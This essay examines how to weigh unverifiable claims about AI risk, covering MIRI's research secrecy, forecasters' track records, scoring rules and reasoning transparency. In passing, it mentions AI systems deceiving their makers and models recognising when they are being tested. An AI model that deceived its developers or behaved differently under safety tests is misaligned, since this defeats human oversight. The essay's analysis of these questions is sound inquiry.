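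Taylor also thought that AI researchers punished doubters. Her examples were the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose colleagues at MIT avoided being seen at lunch with him after he criticised the field in 1965, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, whose critics told him to offer solutions instead of complaints. One of those critics, the AI professor Zachary Lipton, replied that she had quoted him slightly out of context and that he was more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was. She apologised and added a note.

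Taylor's claim was milder than her title. She mostly blamed motivated reasoning, in which people come to believe what suits them without noticing, and she did not think most people involved were consciously lying. She allowed that some researchers might have private information pointing to AGI within twenty years, though she thought it unlikely.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, objected first to the words "lie" and "scam". He expected that Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar trying to scam people and then explained that he meant only that she was probably biased like everyone else. Taylor answered with the example of Bernie Madoff, who ran the largest known pyramid scheme. She said she did not know how aware Madoff was that he was lying, but the scheme worked the same way regardless.

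Alexander also argued that Taylor had counted biases on only one side. Businesses might be too optimistic about AI, but most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked at non-profits. He thought someone could have written an equally compelling essay about biases towards long timelines, or about biases for or against almost any view. If so, her essay was not evidence, because people should not change their beliefs in response to an argument they would have seen whether or not its conclusion was true. He suggested surveying AI researchers about which opinions they would be uncomfortable stating. Taylor replied that she could not have written an equally compelling essay for the other side without lying. She compared her essay to the case one side presents in court, which is worth hearing because some cases are stronger than others.

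Other commenters disagreed about what the incentives encouraged people to say. One thought non-profits and academics had even more reason than businesses to call a technology dangerous, because they sell advice about it. Another thought most AI researchers leaned towards long timelines, because those who remembered earlier collapses in funding feared hype. With incentives in both directions, it is hard to say which way the average forecast is biased.

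Taylor's argument works best as a reason to ignore the secret part of the claim. If an organisation would claim to have secret reasons whether or not it had any, the claim is not evidence either way, so it is no reason to conclude that AGI is far away. Taylor did believe that AGI was probably not close, but she based this on her view of the technical arguments, which she said Marcus had made well enough.

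The public debate may also be missing one side. One commenter gave the example of Alice, who will not discuss biological weapons because she is afraid of giving terrorists ideas. Someone else then writes that such weapons are too hard to make to be worth worrying about. Alice could refute this only by explaining how to make them, so she keeps quiet, and readers see only one argument. But the same commenter also warned against trusting secret reasons too readily. According to this commenter, the Soviet Union saw that the American space shuttle would not save money as promised, wrongly assumed that it must have a secret purpose, and built a copy to be ready when the purpose emerged.

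Another participant proposed that people publish their probabilities for AGI even when they cannot publish all their reasons, and say roughly how much of their case rests on the reasons they withhold. The participant thought there was very little downside to saying which kinds of reasoning persuade you most.

Events since then have better matched the views of those who expected rapid progress. Six years later, one commenter returned to say that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and that the "boosters" of 2019 had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives. But a forecast can be right even if the secret reasons for it were bad, and nobody outside has seen those reasons.

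### How secrecy felt from the inside

In 2021 Taylor wrote about her time at MIRI, which she had left in 2017, before the policy became public. She said many researchers were already working on secret projects, and that she and others were told not to ask one another about their work, in case someone had to reveal that they were on one. Instead, they were supposed to go to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. She also said people pressed her to accept that AGI was coming soon and told her she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in general terms.

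Readers disagreed about how much MIRI was to blame for Taylor's distress in that period. Alexander argued that a circle of friends outside the institute contributed more, and Taylor disputed his account.

If her description of the rules is accurate, outsiders could learn less from MIRI's staff. Soares had presented secrecy as a way to let colleagues talk freely among themselves. But if researchers could not ask about each other's projects, ten employees who vouched for the secret research had not each examined it, and several may have been relying on the same few executives.

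In 2023, Thomas Kwa published an account of working on a small research team at MIRI, in which he listed secrecy among the things that had made the team's work harder. Neither account proves what conditions were like for everyone, but both came from people who had worked under the rules, and neither matches the freedom that Soares described at the closed retreats.

### How the research turned out

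In 2018, Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research it had begun in 2017 to die soon. In December 2020, MIRI reported that it had made limited progress on this research and that its leaders were looking for more promising approaches. It later said the research push had not succeeded.

The failure of MIRI's approach is some evidence against relying on a team's excitement about its own unpublished results. It is only weak evidence that MIRI was a bad choice for donors, because they were funding a long shot. Suppose a donor in 2018 thought MIRI's approach was equally likely to be good or poor, and that a good approach had an 80 per cent chance of failing and a poor one 98 per cent. After seeing it fail, the donor should lower their estimate of the chance that the approach was good from 50 per cent to about 45. A donor who had expected success should change their mind much more.

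The outcome also gives little support to the harsher suspicions, because MIRI told its donors that the work was going badly. An organisation that had invented its secrets to attract money could have kept hinting at progress for years, and few people could have contradicted it. The supporter who trusted MIRI to report bad news was right, and Larks was probably too quick to dismiss the first sign of trouble in 2019. But MIRI's honesty about its progress did not make its researchers good judges of which ideas would work.

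Nobody outside MIRI can say why the research failed. The problem may have been too hard for anyone, or the approach may have had a flaw that an outside mathematician would have noticed in the first month. The supporter had argued that critics would have added little, but MIRI kept the work from them, so nobody can test that claim. The main benefit Soares hoped for is just as hard to check, because outsiders cannot tell whether a secret idea would have helped someone build dangerous AI.

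## What does a track record show?

Goldman thought past predictions might be a novice's best evidence about an expert, but donors deciding whether to trust MIRI's secret research had few predictions to check. People who forecast in public provide more. AI safety researchers have argued at length about whose old predictions held up, usually because they want to know how far to trust that person's view on whether AI will kill everyone.

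### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time. Someone who knows nothing about ten questions can say "50 per cent" to each and be perfectly calibrated if five turn out yes, but their answers don't help anyone predict which five.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, of which five happen.

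| Forecaster | Forecasts | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 50% for all ten | Five of the ten happened | 0.25 |
| Calibrated | 80% for five, 20% for the other five | Four of the first five happened, and one of the others | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 100% for the same first five, 0% for the others | As above | 0.20 |

The calibrated and overconfident forecasters leaned the same way on every question and were wrong about the same two events. The overconfident one does worse because the penalty for a miss is a full point at 100 per cent confidence and 0.64 at 80 per cent.

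Calibration is hard to measure because many forecasts can depend on few events. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers, made predictions about AI in 2025. They could add a range that they were 80 per cent sure contained the answer. Across seven questions, about 77 per cent of the 906 ranges contained the correct answer, which looks like excellent calibration. But the figure was 87 per cent for a coding test and only 58 per cent for the revenue of three AI companies, which most people badly underestimated. With only seven outcomes, one more surprise like the revenue could have made the group look overconfident.

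### How little ten predictions prove

Suppose a colleague has made ten yes-or-no predictions and got eight right. The hearer wants to know whether this person is usually right 80 per cent of the time or only 60 per cent. There are 45 ways to choose which eight predictions come true, so the chances of exactly eight hits are

45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 30 per cent for the better forecaster, and

45 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 12 per cent for the worse one.

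The better forecaster is therefore about 2.5 times as likely as the worse one to produce this record. Someone who started at even odds should be 71 per cent confident that the colleague is the better forecaster. If the colleague had got 32 of 40 predictions right, the ratio would be about 39 instead of 2.5.

This calculation assumes that the predictions are independent, but predictions about AI rarely are. If all ten depend on whether progress speeds up, they are close to being one prediction. In the extreme case where they all succeed or fail together, the better forecaster is only 1.33 times (0.8 ÷ 0.6) as likely to get all ten right, and the hearer's confidence that this is the better forecaster should rise from 50 per cent to 57 per cent.

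People also tend to look up a forecaster's record because they have already heard that it is good. If 100 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about five of them will get at least eight right. Anyone who hears only about those five will mistake them for experts.

### The case against special deference to Yudkowsky

In 2022 Yudkowsky began to say publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thought that many newcomers were alarmed by the fact that Yudkowsky believed this, since his first essay on the subject contained no substantial new arguments. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), he argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. (He noted that Yudkowsky does not ask people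 to defer to him.)

Garfinkel gave six examples and considered two of them fairly clear-cut. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute was designing a programming language called Flare for this project, and promised in the documentation that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could.

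The next three examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a small team with little computing power to find a deep insight and write a program that could improve itself. As Garfinkel understood the scenario, AI would have little effect on the world before this program, which would take over the world soon after it was written. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data.

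By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50 per cent, based on arguments that Garfinkel thought had crucial gaps. In 2016 he emphasised "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem that any agent with consistent enough preferences acts as if it were maximising some quantity. Critics, including the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, replied that the theorem is little help in predicting how real AI systems will behave.

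Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had not publicly taken this record into account. Yudkowsky had written about his early mistakes, but mainly to explain why he took so long to worry about AI.

Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. He had not fully read some of the works he described, and thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that he would later want to correct something. He justified the selection by saying that many readers already respected Yudkowsky greatly and that Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes.

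After a long discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he should have either defended his main conclusion properly or dropped it. He had shown that Yudkowsky had made some bad predictions, but he had barely tried to weigh them against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject and role in developing the arguments. He also thought he should have explained how he found the examples. A few years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists from the field and had come to think that a dramatic and overconfident prediction had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. When he realised that he couldn't defend such a broad claim, he kept the examples and labelled them cherry-picked. He was also willing to remove the example about coherence arguments.

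He still believed that the record showed a bias towards dramatic predictions. He also denied that the first person to take an idea seriously is necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. The first people to believe an idea have usually thought about it the longest, but they may be attached to it, and some may have been early because they were too confident before there was evidence. People who accept the idea later have at least shown that they can change their minds.

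### What his critics said

One critic objected that using a prediction from 1999 was like digging up someone's school essays. Yudkowsky asks readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and he had described the forecast about his own team as only a guess. Garfinkel answered that very few people in their late teens or early twenties decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to deal with it. The old prediction also closely resembled the current one. Garfinkel added that old forecasts have the clearest outcomes.

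The critic also saw a contradiction in the last of the six examples. Yudkowsky still believed the three disputed arguments, so no one could reasonably expect him to list them among his mistakes.

Other defenders argued that the early forecasts look better when compared with what other people believed at the time. In 1999 Yudkowsky had also written that the most realistic date for an AI to transcend human intelligence was 2020. One commenter pointed out that almost everyone else at the time would have called the idea ridiculous or put it far in the future. If such an AI arrives in the late 2020s, 2020 will have been a better guess than most. This is a fair way to compare forecasters, but it doesn't defend the nanotechnology prediction, because the people who ignored that danger were right.

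Ngo made the most important objection, which was that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. Most people in the field have no comparable list of errors because they never made comparable claims. He thought Yudkowsky had proved to be one of the best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and that the effective altruism community's shift towards his views was stronger evidence than anything Garfinkel had listed. Garfinkel replied that a person can be an unusually original thinker without giving unusually reliable probabilities. He did not dispute Yudkowsky's originality, but most people in the community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

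Ngo also pointed out a flaw in comparing people's public forecasts. Some people state their independent impressions, while others state their all-things-considered views, which usually look better calibrated because they take other people's opinions into account. A community that rewards calibration will end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others, and will ignore those who supply the ideas.

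Ngo and Shah tried to work out how much an overconfident estimate would matter to a funder. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99 per cent. On that view, preventing a deadly pandemic matters only in the one future in 10,000 where AI doesn't kill everyone. Shah's own figure was below 50 per cent, which leaves more than half the value of the work. A funder who adopted Yudkowsky's estimate instead of Shah's would value pandemic work thousands of times less.

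Ngo replied that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's numbers unadjusted. He considered a project that would be valuable only if a few of Yudkowsky's main claims were right. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of them and everyone else thinks they are 10 per cent likely. A funder could halve Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, then give it 30 per cent of the weight and everyone else's figure 70 per cent. The result is 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 10, or 20.5 per cent, which makes the project about twice as valuable as it would be to a funder who ignored Yudkowsky. Ngo thought a factor of two was small for such decisions.

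The same approach makes Shah's example much less extreme. Even if 30 per cent of the weight goes to a worldview in which pandemic work is worthless, the work keeps 70 per cent of its value. Shah was not satisfied, because doubling the weight on one worldview, from 10 to 20 per cent, could double the money and people devoted to it. Still, Garfinkel's warning matters most for people who adopt Yudkowsky's view entirely, and he was writing mainly for newcomers, who are the most likely to do so.

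Another commenter thought Yudkowsky was among the ten best people in the world to defer to on AGI, and arguably the best, but also considered him overconfident, both now and in the past. The commenter compared him to the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw the atomic bomb years before others but also predicted that the Nazis would win the war. The commenter advised readers to accept Yudkowsky's view that "we're probably doomed", but not that the chance was 99 per cent.

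Some people objected to examining Yudkowsky's track record at all. One commenter said that Yudkowsky had set out his arguments at length, so anyone who disagreed should refute them and leave his credibility alone. Garfinkel agreed that examining arguments is generally more useful, and said he would worry if the most engaged people spent more than a fifth as much time on track records as on arguments. But someone with no training in chemistry and ten hours to spend on nanotechnology would learn more by finding out which experts to believe. The objection is also weaker for unverifiable claims, because if a researcher keeps the argument secret, their record may be all there is to examine.

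### What AI progress has done to the disputed examples

Events since 2022 have counted against much of what Yudkowsky expected in 2008. AI companies have relied on enormous amounts of computing power, and AI was already a large business before any system could take over the world. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. No team has pulled far ahead in secret either. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the gap between the leading American companies is no more than about two months. Hanson did not foresee this kind of AI either. He had praised Cyc, a project to enter knowledge into computers by hand, which Garfinkel considered a dead end.

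Nobody yet knows whether there will be a sudden jump once AI can do AI research. The same two forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, expected superintelligence to follow the full automation of coding by about one year and two years respectively. That is still very fast, though far slower than the most extreme version of Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the economy might grow by many orders of magnitude within weeks of the AI acquiring nanotechnology. One of Garfinkel's critics had argued that it makes little difference to the danger whether the transition takes a week or four years. Garfinkel's remark that many researchers had moved away from sudden take-off is therefore less damaging to Yudkowsky than it seemed in 2022.

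Progress has also been faster than most forecasters expected, which fits Yudkowsky's general view that people should prepare early. It is much weaker evidence about coherence or his early arguments for doom, because those concern what goals very powerful systems will have. Someone could correctly predict that such systems are coming without being right that they will kill everyone.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

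Kokotajlo has the most admired record in the field. In 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed some exceptions. The story predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that had not materialised.

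Kokotajlo's story was specific enough to be wrong in many places, so its successes are stronger evidence than a vague prophecy's would be. But Alexander co-wrote Kokotajlo's next scenario and was introducing it to readers, so he was not an independent judge. Another reader asked how surprising the 2021 story had been. If the best-informed people of the time would have thought it the obvious default, the story shows that Kokotajlo was well informed, but not that he could predict better than they could.

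The next scenario, *AI 2027*, was published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence within 2027. Lifland, another co-author, said in a podcast interview (AXRP's *50*, 2026) that the authors wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. More detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly, but gives people something definite to test. The dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication the authors' medians were somewhat later, which they disclosed in a footnote on the front page.

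Yudkowsky thought the title "AI 2027" would damage people's credibility when 2027 arrived. Kokotajlo replied that he had preferred other titles and would probably have dropped this one if Yudkowsky had objected in time. The title does make the scenario hard to score. Most of the authors thought 2027 was slightly too early, so readers who treat it as their forecast will mark them down for a date most of them didn't predict, but no one can mark them down at all if the scenario is only a story.

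In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, but the leading company in the scenario reached that valuation in June.

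The figure of 65 per cent depended on several judgements. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to stop these from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent. They also had to choose what to compare reality with when they measured the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their original model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. (Critics have attacked the model itself as well.)

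The authors also graded how much AI was speeding up AI research and found it well behind their forecast. After the newsletter Second Thoughts discussed the low score, one author explained that they had mostly changed their minds about how large the speed-up had been at the start, and much less about how fast it had grown. The score therefore partly measures the authors' opinions.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions have an obvious conflict of interest. Lifland and Kokotajlo reduced the problem by publishing a spreadsheet of every measurable prediction, reporting the unflattering results, and noting that some descriptions were easy to get right because they were already true in April 2025. At 65 per cent of the pace they originally forecast, the leap to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved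 those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In two of the three errors that Alexander listed, events came sooner than Kokotajlo had predicted in 2021, but events in 2025 came later than he had predicted. A listener therefore can't correct his forecasts by simply adding or subtracting a few years. The most important parts of *AI 2027* are still untested. One reader of the authors' grading pointed out that nobody can grade a prediction that a model is "aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

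### Cotra and the year 2050

Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, drew on a 2020 report by its employee Ajeya Cotra for much of its early thinking about AI timelines. Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world. These included the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime and all the computation in the evolution of life. She combined her estimates with forecasts of the price of computing and arrived at a median date of around 2050 for such an AI.

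Many people now expect such systems much sooner, and in 2025 and 2026 people in the field argued about how much blame she deserved. Yudkowsky had rejected the method in a long reply in 2021. He later summarised his argument as being that neither of them knew the answer, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on knowing the direction of the error, her timelines were too long. He thought it better to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of wrong things.

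A commenter said that Yudkowsky was now calling people who expected AGI around 2050 fools, but had made predictions of his own, though less openly. Yudkowsky had bet on the world ending by 2030, had tweeted that children might not live to see kindergarten, and had rarely criticised anyone for expecting AGI too soon. The commenter inferred from this that his median forecast was around 2028 to 2030. The commenter thought it nearly as likely as not that AI capable of destroying humanity would arrive after 2037, in which case Cotra's forecast would have been closer. The commenter added that several prominent people had predicted AGI by about 2027, and that Cotra would deserve credit for resisting them if they were wrong.

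Cotra has done very well on questions that resolve sooner, coming third out of 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed. This doesn't show that the 2020 report's method was sound, since a good forecaster can still choose a bad method, but it counts against the idea that a forecaster with a median of 2050 must have had poor judgement.

The dispute also shows that judging researchers by their track records can favour those who don't commit to precise forecasts. Cotra published a number and her reasoning, so critics can say exactly where she went wrong. Colleagues have had to reconstruct Yudkowsky's forecast from a bet, a tweet and his choice of opponents, and he can dispute each reconstruction. He is right, though, that false precision can mislead a funder.

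### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

Even a long and fair track record consists mostly of questions that are settled quickly. It helps in judging someone's estimate of extinction risk only if people who are good at answering those questions are also good at estimating that risk. The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute used its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to try to find out whether they are.

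From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and answered dozens of shorter-term questions. Some were experts on these risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years. They exchanged arguments and could earn money by persuading one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent, and the two groups disagreed most about AI.

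Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. Participants suggested some practical reasons for this. They mostly argued in written comments with anonymous teammates, and one often waited more than a week for a reply. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

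The experts may not have been typical. About 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who agreed to spend months on such a strange project were unusually open to strange conclusions.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reported almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule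 that assumed nothing would change.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
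| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results don't show that the experts were also right to worry more about extinction. If the results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. But all four came from the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models. If they count as one surprise, the ratio is only about 2.5, and it is evidence about the speed of AI progress, not about whether AI will kill people.

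The organisers found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of each long-run risk. Similarly, in the Epoch AI survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025's benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later.

This does not show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, because the 38 questions also covered topics such as hydrogen prices, and participants' scores were too close together to separate good judges from bad ones reliably. More answers are due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. For now, the scores are almost no help in deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

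In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to agree in advance on what would change their minds. Some gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and others only 0.12 per cent. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would move their estimates most. Such agreement makes a future track record more meaningful, because neither side can later dismiss the results as irrelevant.

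### Scoring answers before anyone can check them

Researchers have also developed ways to score a forecast without waiting for the event. In reciprocal scoring, organisers split forecasters into two panels that cannot talk to each other, and score each person on how closely they predict the other panel's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other panel to try hard to be accurate, their best strategy is usually to do the same.

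Suppose two panels estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 under reciprocal scoring, which compares each person's answer with the other panel's median. If that median is 3 per cent and the penalty is the square of the error in percentage points, an answer of 4 loses 1 point and an answer of 10 loses 49. Now suppose the person who answered 10 had seen an unpublished result that made 10 per cent the right answer. If they knew the other panel had not seen it, their best answer would still be 3. Reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict what informed colleagues will think, and doesn't reward them for evidence that only they have.

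The tournament asked participants to make their own forecasts and to predict other people's. Those who best predicted others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction. This may be because they had better judgement, or because people who understand the common view are more likely to hold it. A commenter noticed that some of the most successful forecasters in a separate annual contest gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, though there were only three of them.

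The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is meant to reward honesty even when most people disagree with the speaker. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(share who gave it ÷ average share predicted for it),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. People also lose points for inaccurate predictions.

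Suppose an organiser asks 100 researchers whether advanced AI systems will deceive their makers. Forty say yes and predict that 40 per cent of the group will say yes. Sixty say no and predict that 20 per cent will say yes.

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 26% | +0.42 | 0 |
| No | 60% | 71% | −0.17 | −0.10 |

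The minority scores higher because its view is more common than the group expected. People who hold an opinion have some reason to think others share it, so each person expects the group to underestimate how common their honest answer is. Prelec showed that honesty is then the best strategy if the group is large, everyone else answers honestly, and all of them have the same prior beliefs.

These conditions are hard to meet in a small field whose members may well have different priors. The scores also reward sincere answers, whether or not they are correct. If the 40 researchers had all picked up the same mistake from one persuasive colleague, and the other 60 didn't know how far it had spread, the mistaken answer would still score +0.42. And if everyone had read everyone else's opinions online, they would predict the shares correctly, and both answers would score zero.

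## How far can public reasoning stand in for proof?

Track records and scoring rules test a person's answers but not the reasons behind them. Researchers can also publish their reasons for a claim that nobody can check yet. This can't prove that AI will be dangerous by a certain year, but it breaks one unverifiable claim into many smaller ones, some of which readers can check.

### Reasoning transparency

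Luke Muehlhauser (2017), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the standard guide to public reasoning, which the organization calls reasoning transparency. He wanted readers of any analysis to be able to judge how much it should change their minds. Scientific papers often make this hard, because their authors seldom say how confident they are in each claim and may cite a whole book without giving a page number.

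Muehlhauser's main advice was to open with a summary that links each conclusion to the argument for it, so that readers can go straight to the one they doubt. He also advised authors to say which considerations matter most. He criticised his own report on carbohydrates and obesity for not making clear that he had relied mostly on randomised trials. A reader who knows this can check the trials and skip the rest. He also wanted authors to say how confident they are in each major claim and what sort of support they have for it, so that readers can tell which claims are guesses.

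The support for a claim might be a careful study of several papers, a quick skim of one, or a vague impression from talking to experts. A writer can say which in a few words, such as "Supposedly (I haven't checked)". When Muehlhauser estimated the cost of some sleep research, he warned that his figures came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten. In a report on consciousness, he told readers not to treat its four key assumptions as results of the investigation, because he had accepted them before he started.

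Explaining one's reasoning thoroughly takes a lot of work. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, published a review of a single malaria charity with 125 endnotes, and Muehlhauser did not think most authors should go that far. He also allowed for reasons that an author can't share. One of his examples came from a post based on many undocumented conversations. Its author admitted this and separated the well-supported parts of the argument from those that relied on private information. This doesn't make the private part more believable, but it lets readers see how much of the argument remains without it.

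Suppose a researcher writes, "Everyone inside the companies knows that safety tests will soon be useless, and the evidence is clear." A transparent version, with invented details, might read as follows.

| Original words | Transparent version | What a reader can now do |
|---|---|---|
| "Everyone inside the companies knows" | "Four employees of two companies told me this privately. Two of them are on the same team." | Count three or four sources, not a whole industry |
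| "safety tests" | "I mean tests where staff give a model a chance to misbehave and watch what it does." | See that the claim leaves out other kinds of test |
| "will soon be useless" | "I think it 60 per cent likely that a leading company will say by the end of 2028 that it no longer bases release decisions on them." | Score the prediction |
| "the evidence is clear" | "My main reason is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. I have skimmed two papers on this and not checked their data." | Read the two papers |
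| (nothing) | "Without the private conversations I would say 50 per cent. Without the papers I would say 25." | Use the 50 if the conversations seem worthless |

The new version is longer and less exciting, and still doesn't prove anything. But a colleague who distrusts anonymous insiders no longer has to accept or reject the claim as a whole.

### Easy to argue with

In 2022 the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand called a similar quality epistemic legibility, which she described as being easy to argue with. She considers it separate from being right. If an author gives a figure for England's GDP in 1700 and names the tax records and method behind it, a reader can find the mistake if the figure is wrong. The reader has little to check if the author says only that England was historically rich.

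Van Nostrand got the idea from her "epistemic spot checks". Before spending much time on a non-fiction book, she checks whether the evidence supports some of its claims. These checks are better at exposing a bad book than at certifying a good one. If 30 per cent of a book's claims were false, ten claims picked at random would all hold up only about 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰), but if 10 per cent were false, they would all hold up 35 per cent of the time.

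Some claims also matter far more than others. Van Nostrand had expected James C. Scott's *Against the Grain*, a history of the earliest states, to be the easiest book she had ever checked, because Scott labelled his sources and conclusions so well. His date for the first walled state matched the first result she found. But then she wondered what counted as a state, and found that he had not defined the word in the first three chapters.

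Spot checks of an AI forecast have a similar limit. A reader can check whether a cited experiment took place or what computing power cost last year. But an author could get these facts right and still make a mistake in inferring a date for AGI from them, and that inference is usually what people disagree about.

Writing clearly also makes an author easier to criticise. Van Nostrand could criticise the psychologist Carol Dweck's book *Mindset* in detail because Dweck had described her experiments precisely, down to the words the experimenters used to praise children. To answer a vague argument, a critic must imagine every reason someone might have for it and refute them all. Van Nostrand often doesn't reply to such arguments, which she recognises is unfair to clear authors. Because only the clear authors collect public refutations, as Cotra did for her 2050 forecast, an onlooker may conclude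 that the vague authors were right. Van Nostrand ended by apologising to Dweck for most of the vigour of her criticism, though she still thought Dweck was wrong.

She doesn't want people to demand full legibility from everyone. She thinks it's fine to share a half-formed idea and ask others not to attack it yet, as long as the speaker doesn't also ask them to do much because of it. This seems like a good rule for AI safety, where people sometimes change careers because of an impression that someone else couldn't explain.

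### Judgement that nobody can spell out

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied to Van Nostrand in *Limits to Legibility* (2022). He thought society as a whole would benefit from more transparent reasoning, but doubted that people already trying hard to reason well should aim for much more of it.

Kulveit's main example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. One part searches through possible sequences of moves, which people can read. The other is a neural network that estimates how promising a position is, based on an enormous number of past games. Nobody can easily say why it prefers one position to another. Kulveit thinks human experts work similarly, and that much of their skill is in the part they can't explain.

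He also thinks people often reach a conclusion by intuition and then produce a respectable argument for it. If someone refutes the argument, they may keep the belief because the argument was never their real reason for it, or they may give up a good intuition because they defended it badly.

Kulveit illustrated this with three versions of a conversation about whether to teach somebody "Getting Things Done", a system for organising tasks. In one, the speaker feels that it won't help the person but doesn't know exactly why. In another, the speaker tries to be more legible by citing some Twitter threads about research on motivation and creativity. The listener points out that the studies are weak, and the speaker gives in. The speaker's actual reason is a sense of what this person is like, which the two of them haven't discussed.

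In the version Kulveit prefers, the speaker admits having no transparent explanation for the feeling but says it probably came from meeting about a hundred people on various courses. The speaker adds that similar feelings had been right more than half the time.

This is much more useful, though the listener also needs to know how often such plans go badly anyway. If only one in ten does, a feeling of doom that proves right half the time raises the chance of failure from 10% to 50%. If half do, the feeling adds no information. The speaker may also remember the feelings that came true better than those that didn't, so a written list would be better evidence. One commenter thought the speaker could have gone further and predicted, for example, that the person would become more anxious or abandon the system after two weeks. Predictions like these let people compare two intuitions even if neither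 person can explain theirs.

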